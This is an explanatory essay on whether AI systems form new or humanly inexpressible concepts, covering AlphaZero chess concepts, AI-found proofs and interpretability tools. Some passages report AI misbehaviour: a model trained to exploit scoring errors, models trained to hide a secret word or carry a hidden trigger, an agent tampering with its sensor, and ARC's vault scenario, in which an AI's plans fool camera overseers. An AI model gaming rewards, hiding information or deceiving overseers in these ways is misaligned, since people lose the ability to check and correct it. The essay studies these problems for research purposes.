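Schut and colleagues report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after studying, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. On an ordinary significance test, the probability of a change this large arising by chance would then be at least about 2 per cent. So the improvement is probably real but less certain than the published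 figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that only a larger one could support statistical conclusions.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group. Other grandmasters could have taken both tests but studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the players learned the concepts or just learned from AlphaZero's solutions to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it matters less for top players, who look for unusual moves anyway.

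Their experiment with student networks did include such a comparison. Networks trained on a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than networks trained on random positions did, so the examples seem to be good training for chess in general. This makes the human scores harder to interpret, because the grandmasters may also have learned something broader than the concept they were studying.

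The study also counts an answer as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is strong enough that its moves are usually worth copying, but a player who finds an equally good alternative gets no credit. Separate training runs of AlphaZero produced different preferred replies in the Ruy Lopez, so one version's move would often be marked wrong if it were graded against another's.

Even if the players learned what AlphaZero's examples had in common, they may not have acquired a concept. They had to find moves in new positions, which is a form of sorting. Nobody tested whether they could explain the idea, draw conclusions from it or combine it with other ideas. English speakers can tell "r" from "l" without having a concept of either sound, and a grandmaster might recognize a type of position in the same way.

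### New ideas or new combinations?

The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts they found often combine familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. For example, players have long known how to provoke a weak pawn move and when to sacrifice a queen, and the first puzzle combines the two. If the players learned such a concept, it was probably both a new combination of concepts they already had (grade 1) and a concept new to humanity (grade 3).

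Schut and colleagues suggest that human players may have missed these combinations because they approach a position with fixed expectations about which concepts are relevant, whereas AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. If they are right, these concepts resemble the ones that Rule and Piantadosi call mildly anti-possessed, which are harder to learn because of what the learner already knows.

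Inside AlphaZero, the concept is a single direction, so it may not be a combination of other concepts there. The researchers compared this direction with those for known concepts and found links to space and to the recapture of pieces, but these links don't define it. They admit that what unites the two puzzles isn't clear to a human. Their descriptions may also make the concept look more familiar than it is, because they can use only existing words and a truly new concept might need a new one.

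It's also unclear whether people have learned from AlphaZero in ordinary play. Enough of its games are public for a book, *Game Changer*, to have analysed some of its recurring ideas in detail, and other researchers have asked whether top players have since adopted them. Adopting these ideas would be stronger evidence of concept learning if players used them in their own plans and taught them to others.

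Chess suits this kind of research because people can measure whether a new idea works. Schut and colleagues note that this is harder at the frontiers of science and medicine. Researchers in these fields use concept-based methods, for example on heart scans and health records, but these methods mostly explain a model's decisions in terms that people already have.

### Proofs by machine

Mathematics offers another exact test of whether an idea works, and in 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". Checking every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps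 for some fixed c above zero.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time has an exponent proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n)

The factor after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-two logarithms, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶. The result matters for theory rather than for solving 3-SAT problems in practice.

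Fortnow describes what the algorithm achieves but doesn't judge whether its ideas are new. He reports that within days, researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time. People could therefore learn the main argument quickly, which would be surprising if it depended on a concept alien to humans (grade 4).

Another result's history shows more directly where its ideas came from. In ordinary space, a rotation leaves its axis in place, and mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space) must leave some closed subspace in place, other than the zero vector alone and the entire space. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace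 in a more general class of spaces. Anthropic's model Claude proved in November 2026 that such operators exist in Hilbert spaces too.

Claude's proof adapts a construction from another AI. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Claude was already working on the problem when, on 5 November, it read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month. Claude had its proof nine days later. OpenAI had been studying hyperinvariant subspaces, which stay in place under an operator and every operator that commutes with it. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) An operator can have invariant subspaces without having hyperinvariant ones, so OpenAI's goal was easier.

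Both constructions use blocks. OpenAI separated its blocks with projections that commute with the operator. But if a projection commutes with an operator, the projection's outputs form an invariant subspace, which a counterexample must rule out. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small perturbations and built the final operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, each based on a finite-dimensional operator that gives zero when applied enough times.

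Matemáticas y sus fronteras doesn't say whether any of this counts as a new concept. Limits, projections and operators that give zero when applied enough times are all standard, and the main change was to replace one way of handling the blocks with another. The account therefore suggests a new combination of known concepts, made by modifying an earlier one.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

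Both results come with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. New definitions in Lean are only abbreviations, so they add no expressive power. This is also true of definitions written by human mathematicians, so if a new concept had to add expressive power, mathematicians working in Lean would never form one either. A more informative test is whether people can understand an idea and reuse it in other proofs.

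A correct proof doesn't guarantee that humans understand it. Anthropic posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, on Hexagon, an online repository. The entry labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts".

Human proofs can have the same problem. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that when he started graduate school in 1985, his advisor had him read a manuscript by Johan Håstad. He spent hours checking every step, but when his advisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He tells the story in response to complaints about the writing in 712 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. He hopes that people, perhaps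 working with AI, will produce simpler versions.

If an AI proof does contain a new concept, people may likewise notice it only when someone rewrites the proof. Other researchers are already using the 3-SAT result. For example, Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out that it gives a slightly faster way to simulate nondeterministic machines, which can in effect try many possibilities at once. But this relies only on the result, so someone could do it without understanding how the proof works.

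Fortnow doubts that AI will supply the ideas needed to settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in his field. The question is whether a computer can quickly find a solution to every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026), he wrote that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), he explained that a proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, and that nobody has a good approach. He compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon.

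A commenter objected that people could once have said the same about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. A proof had to account for every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually proved the conjecture using techniques that didn't exist when Kepler made it. Fortnow's doubts are about one exceptionally hard problem, and he doesn't argue that AI systems can't form new concepts in general. He also admits that in 2022 he didn't imagine AI models would be finding proofs themselves in less than five years, and says he has given up predicting what they will prove next.

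## Do neural networks have concepts that human language cannot express?

Nobody has yet shown that a neural network has a concept people can't understand. But researchers have found features without names, image patterns that people can barely see, and a lot of network activity that their tools don't explain. Whether any of this involves concepts that human language cannot express depends partly on what "cannot express" means.

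### What would count

A concept is alien if a model uses it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that capable neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. In the strong form of the conjecture, people could understand everything important about such a system if they had enough time, clear explanations and memory aids. In the weak form, they could understand most of it. Neither form is precise yet, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not specify which systems it covers or how to measure "most".

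A neural network's concept is inexpressible in practice if every description of it is too long for a person to reason with. In principle, people can already express everything a network does, because they can print out its weights and do the arithmetic by hand. But a model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it reads. Someone doing one per second without a break would need about 250 years to follow a single word. They would then have a complete description of the network's activity but still be unable to use its concepts in their own thinking.

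People who ask whether networks have inexpressible concepts may have any of these situations in mind:

- **No word yet.** People have the concept or could easily learn it, but their language has no short name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the Dutch "gezelligheid", a warm, cosy feeling in company. English has no such word, but English speakers understand the explanation.
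- **Not yet interpreted.** Nobody has worked out what some internal state stands for, perhaps because nobody has looked or because the tools are poor.
- **Not interpretable.** No explanation would make the concept usable for people.

A concept is alien only if it isn't interpretable. That is hard to show, because a failed attempt to interpret a concept might only mean that researchers need better tools. Better evidence would be a concept that other networks could learn from examples but people couldn't, even with the same examples and plenty of time. The grandmaster study came close to testing this, and the players seem to have learned something.

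### Davidson's argument

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thinkers have different conceptual schemes only if they have languages that they can't translate into one another.
2. A completely alien scheme would therefore be a language whose sentences were largely true but which nobody could translate into ours.
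3. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by translating it. "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.
4. We therefore can't make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable.

Davidson added that if we couldn't translate any of a creature's noises, we would have no reason to think they were a language. He also doubted that anyone could identify a partly alien conceptual scheme. An interpreter has to assume that a speaker is right about most things, since otherwise she can't work out what his words mean. If they still seem to disagree, she can suppose that he has either a different belief or a different concept, and Davidson thought that no evidence could settle which.

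Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes reality depend on what people can understand. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could talk and reason, but they could never understand general relativity. A philosopher among them who argued like Davidson would wrongly conclude that there was nothing there to understand. Similarly, other beings might understand things that we never could.

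Nagel's objection works against the claim that every concept must be translatable into our language. It is weaker against Davidson's claim about complete failure of translation, because the nine-year-olds could translate much of what adults say. Complete failure isn't in question for language models, since they already use human languages. Davidson's doubts about partial failure apply less well to networks. His interpreter could observe only a speaker's behaviour, whereas researchers can remove an internal state and measure what the network can no longer do. They can therefore learn that a state matters before they can translate it.

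### Patterns that people can barely see

Image classifiers seem to offer a clear example of such states. Slight, carefully chosen changes to the pixels of a dog photograph can make a network classify it as a cat, although people see no difference. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Hewitt and colleagues expect them to persist and cite them as a reason to doubt that human and machine understanding will converge.

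In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such changes can carry useful information:

1. They took photographs from CIFAR-10 and chose one of its ten categories at random for each photograph.
2. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained network put it in the chosen category.
3. They gave the photograph that category as its label. To a person, the result looked like a set of ordinary photographs with random labels.
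4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network classified about 63 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues labelled each photograph as the next category on the list, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently give wrong answers. The new network still classified about 44 per cent correctly. It must have learned from patterns in the slight changes, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features, because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

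Later work has made these features look less like concepts. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are simply errors. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness when networks learn in ways other than sorting pictures into labelled categories. If a concept is a reusable unit of thought, a pattern that helps mainly with one kind of training is a poor candidate.

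People are also somewhat sensitive to these patterns. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the photograph altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very small.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that non-robust features may be artefacts, like lens flares in photographs. A lens flare comes from the way light interacts with the lens. It is neither part of the scene nor exactly a fault in the camera, and someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. Non-robust features might likewise come from the way a network processes pictures. Buckner thinks scientists need to find out which of these artefacts are informative and which are only misleading.

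Non-robust features could track something real and still be understandable to people. People can't see the ultraviolet patterns that bees see on flowers, but they have the concept ULTRAVIOLET and can photograph the patterns with the right camera. Most non-robust features are ones that nobody has interpreted yet.

### Adding with sines and cosines

A network's method can also look strange until someone explains it. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do addition that wraps around to zero after 112, so that 110 + 5 = 2. They worked out almost the entire method by studying the network's weights and activations. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by combining sines and cosines.

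The same method works on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 7 = 4. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. The network would represent these numbers by their cosines (0 and −0.87) and their sines (−1 and −0.5). It would then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

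Finally, it would give each possible answer c the score

cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c

which is highest when c lies at the same angle as the sum. The answer 4, at 120°, scores 1. Its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score to distinguish them reliably. The network therefore adds up scores from several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently, so that a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the circles the network relied on made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those circles improved them.

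Schools don't teach addition this way, but mathematicians have known the identities for centuries. The network's method is a new use of familiar concepts, and anyone who knows trigonometry can follow it. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that some medium-sized language models also represent numbers partly as positions on circles and use these positions to add. But it is unusually easy to recognise what a network is doing when it does arithmetic, because arithmetic has exact answers and a well-developed theory, unlike most of what a language model does.

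### What sparse autoencoders and probes leave out

Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for listing a language model's features, but they capture only part of its activity. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with a related kind of network whose features they could interpret. The resulting model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

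The rest of a model's activity may include familiar information in a form that the method handles badly, so it isn't necessarily alien. The lists of features also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30 per cent of the features matched. Because the results vary this much, a feature that makes no sense to people may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

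Researchers can't read millions of features themselves, so they have language models write the descriptions. One model looks at texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another uses only the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 and applied it to the 307,200 individual units of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features usually score higher than descriptions of individual units.

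High scores can also be misleading. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that the test can't distinguish what a feature does from something that tends to accompany it. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found that features from language models with random weights could score about as well as features from trained ones. A description can therefore be accurate about which texts activate a feature even if the model has learned nothing.

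Probes can't reveal alien concepts, because they find only what a researcher has chosen to look for. They can also find information that the model doesn't use. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models on a reasoning task in which details such as verb tense didn't affect the answer, but their probes could still detect these details in the activations.

Researchers can detect such unused information by changing the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool that finds a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. Strengthening that direction makes the model more likely to say the word at some point. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's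 language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in both cases, but the model didn't rely on it to write Spanish.

### Odd words in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers" in its reasoning in unusual ways that were hard to follow. Training that rewards correct answers doesn't require the reasoning to be readable, so the wording can drift from ordinary usage.

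An odd word may be shorthand for a familiar idea, or it may do nothing. Researchers could test this by replacing the word with an ordinary paraphrase and checking whether the model still reaches the same answer. If it does, ordinary language can express whatever the word contributed.

### Teaching a model a new word

A technique called neologism learning uses a test like this. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, teach a language model a made-up word and then ask it what the word means. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word-piece in its vocabulary. The procedure is as follows:

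1. Add a new word and give it the embedding of an unrelated existing word as a starting point.
2. Collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer", along with answers that have some chosen quality, such as being one sentence long.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the request produces answers of that kind. Every other number in the model stays frozen.
4. Ask the model to define the new word or list synonyms for it.
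5. Put the definition or synonym into a prompt in place of the new word and check whether it has the same effect.

Since nothing else in the model changes, the new word can only draw on what the model could already represent. Hewitt and colleagues measure success by how far a word moves the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. Across seven qualities, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers, the new words covered 92 per cent of the distance on average. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from the first model's answers to a questionnaire, covered 83 per cent. The best single-word synonyms covered 39 per cent.

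Hewitt and colleagues taught a small model, Gemma 3 4B, a new word for single-sentence answers. When they asked it for ten synonyms, the list surprisingly included "lack". They then asked the original model for "a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" produced about 65 per cent of the reduction needed to match them. It also worked on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but their meanings seem unrelated to a human reader.

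The concept here is brevity, which people understand well. Only its link to the word "lack" is strange, and anyone can use that link now that someone has noticed it. The example shows that models can associate words in ways people don't expect, but it gives no reason to think the underlying concept is alien.

Most of the experiments can't reveal alien concepts because the researchers chose the qualities. The word that came closest to capturing a machine's own standard described answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Prompts with this word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for prompts that contained five examples instead. People probably can't judge this quality by reading an answer, but they can define and measure it.

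The test in the fifth step is also weak because a description can produce the expected answers without capturing what the new word means to the model. For wrong answers, the longer description covered 127 per cent of the distance, so it produced worse answers than the training examples. Among other things, it told the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters, an instruction that will produce wrong answers whether or not it captures that meaning.

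Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the procedure with another model, Mistral 7B. When they asked it about a new word for answers suited to children, it sometimes produced other made-up words, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had never been trained to produce.

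### Turning activations into text

Newer methods translate activations directly into sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the oracle had to recover a secret word that the other model had been trained to hide. But a researcher still has to think of the right question, and the question may prompt the oracle to make up a plausible answer.

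A natural language autoencoder explains a model's activations without being asked a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy describes an activation in a few short passages of English. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second rebuild the activation more accurately, and also makes the second better at rebuilding activations from text.

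For three Claude models, the method used fewer than 500 word-pieces of English to recover between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance in the activations. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the second copy always output the average activation. The two copies could in theory have developed a secret code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

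The descriptions have helped explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

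The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. In one test, Claude was writing a couplet, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

Natural language autoencoders can also find concepts that sparse autoencoders miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the systems that score its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the broader idea of exploiting the scoring system. The natural language autoencoder was also trained on general text, though it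 started from a copy of the model under study, and its descriptions mentioned the broader idea. The sparse autoencoder therefore missed a concept that a short English phrase can express.

### Are the descriptions true?

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes are right more often than specific claims, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Removing true claims from a description worsens the rebuilt activation more than removing false ones does, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking any single claim.

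Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies it. A sentence could pick out an activation while being wrong about what it does, just as a phone number identifies a person without describing her. They prefer tests in which researchers change the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. But these tests can still leave it unclear what the researchers changed. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say the model would be penalised, not rewarded, for even numbers, the model gave more odd ones. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influenced the choice, but it might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

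Further training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers for a small model, Qwen3-8B. In one, the autoencoder's descriptions had to reveal how the model was solving a mathematics problem without writing out its steps. Scores on this test rose early in training and then declined, even though the rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate. They suggest that descriptions come to include whatever helps rebuild the activations, such as quotations from the text, at the expense of information that people would find more useful. They reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones.

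### What a translation into English would miss

These methods would be poor at revealing any alien concept a network had. A natural language autoencoder has to produce English, so it would either leave the concept out or describe it in misleading terms. The 20 to 40 per cent of the variance it fails to recover could contain alien concepts, but it could just as well contain noise, ordinary details that didn't fit in the description, or information the second copy couldn't rebuild.

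The method also usually uses activations from only one layer and one position in the text at a time. Bazzani and Mossing found that for some secret words, it worked better on activations from an earlier layer than on those from the layer it was trained on. Giving it activations from many layers at once also helped. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words. An oracle's failure to report a concept is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is missing, and it is not evidence that the concept is inexpressible.

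A model may be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other tools can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know how common this is. But people may easily express what a model can't report about itself. Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on a familiar concept, NATIVE LANGUAGE, by asking it to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The activations seem to contain clues that the model couldn't use when asked directly, although the autoencoder that produced the descriptions may have made some inferences of its own.

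The study of Sonnet 4.5 found that the part of an activation that the model is ready to put into words accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance. The sparse autoencoder features outside that part mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe, so the rest of the activation need not be beyond language. For example, the model can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width without any number words appearing among the words it is ready to output. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers such as 46 do appear, and swapping them changes the answer but not where the model breaks its lines. The model evidently represents the length in some other form, which can still be described in English as "the number of characters in this line".

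The study's tool finds only concepts that match a single word or word-piece, so it misses those that take a phrase to express. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to fill this gap by reading out whole phrases. It tests this method on sentences whose completion requires a known intermediate concept, so again people must already have the concept to check the result.

The nearest thing to an untranslatable description appeared by accident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues normally begin by training the first copy on readable summaries, and penalise it for drifting too far from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text, yet the second copy became better at rebuilding the activations from it, so the text carried information in a form that people couldn't read. Later runs that started from the summaries conveyed most of the variance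 in readable English, so the garbled text probably wasn't the only way to express what the activations contained.

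## What happens to a goal when the concepts that define it are replaced?

Programmers who give an agent a goal have to state it in terms of some set of concepts. If the agent later replaces those concepts with better ones, the goal may stop making sense. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of entities and variables it uses to model the world.

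His example is an agent that starts with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can work out how well any arrangement of moving atoms meets its goal. Then it switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent now predicts the world more accurately but can't tell which outcomes count as success.

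Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reading is only a proxy for what people want, and the agent may manipulate it, for example by holding a match to a thermometer to get a high reading.

### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc assumes that the goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state in the old model. His method translates U into the new model by looking for a map φ from new states to old ones. The agent can then value a new state s as U(φ(s)), the utility of the corresponding old state. If s could correspond to several old states, φ gives each a probability, and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

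To choose among the many possible maps, the method also looks for a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and tests the pair in two ways:

1. Translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction.
2. Corresponding states should produce the same sensor readings.

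A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total error. It measures the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when one probability distribution is a worse approximation of another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so place 4 has a utility of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The program found this map:

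| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc acknowledges that someone might argue for the place one step before the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

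The map isn't exact, because the old corridor has no middle place. If the agent is in new place 3 and moves right, it will arrive at new place 4. In the old model, it would start in old place 2 or 3 and end up in old place 3 or 4. Translating this back with ψ gives a probability of 36 per cent for new place 4, 50 per cent for new place 5 and 14 per cent for new place 3. This prediction adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total error.

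The right end is an easy goal to translate because both corridors have one and the agent can see it. Suppose instead that the goal was to stand in old place 2. The same map would give new place 2 a utility of 1 and new place 3 about 0.5. Whether that is right depends on why someone wanted the agent there. If it was supposed to guard a door next to place 2, half credit for standing in place 3 makes no sense. The method compares only the structure of the two models, so it can't account for such reasons.

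De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only when the models have a finite number of states and the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it needs too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the program got stuck on several different solutions, and the map above is the best of ten runs. The method also needs both models written out in full, which nobody can do for the world model inside a large neural network.

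### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get honest answers from such a network. They imagine an AI system that runs a high-security vault containing a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera feed and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

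Some of those plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads these activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

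People can label training examples only for situations they understand, and at least two very different reporters would fit those labels. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, whereas people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would find the points occupied by the diamond and check which description they fit. Another is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

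| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and the reporters give the same answers in both. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the simulator. If people mislabel three examples in 10,000 because the footage fooled them, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches 9,997.

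Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. Someone could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. A simulator that checks for every trick a human could think of would still match her labels. AI assistants could teach people more science, so that they recognise more tricks. But training a network to predict may take much less compute than training one to explain. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold probably takes less compute to train than one that can also explain why. The vault's predictor could then use some fact about transistors that nobody has learned yet.

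A more speculative idea is to search for the model of the world that would give people the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict the footage but not to answer the question they care about. They would first have to work out which parts of it correspond to their own concepts, a problem that ARC calls ontology identification.

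### Why a bigger gap makes honesty more expensive

If labels can't distinguish the two reporters, training could favour the simpler one. That may well be the translator, because it only has to map between two sets of concepts, while the human simulator has to model how people reason about the whole scene.

However, the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like people's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulating a person takes 1,000 units of complexity. This number doesn't change with the predictor's concepts, because it depends only on how people think. Translation might take 100 units if the predictor represents solid objects, 400 if it represents molecules, and 1,500 if it represents quantum fields. A penalty on complexity would select the translator in the first two cases and the simulator in the third.

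Christiano and colleagues think penalising computing time is more promising. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what happened, whereas the simulator has to reason from the footage. But the penalty helps only if the training questions are hard enough for the time saved to matter.

These are worst-case arguments: ARC rejected a training method if it could describe even one plausible predictor that would defeat the method. They show that good answers on the training questions don't rule out a human simulator, but not that ordinary training usually produces one.

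### Where the research stands

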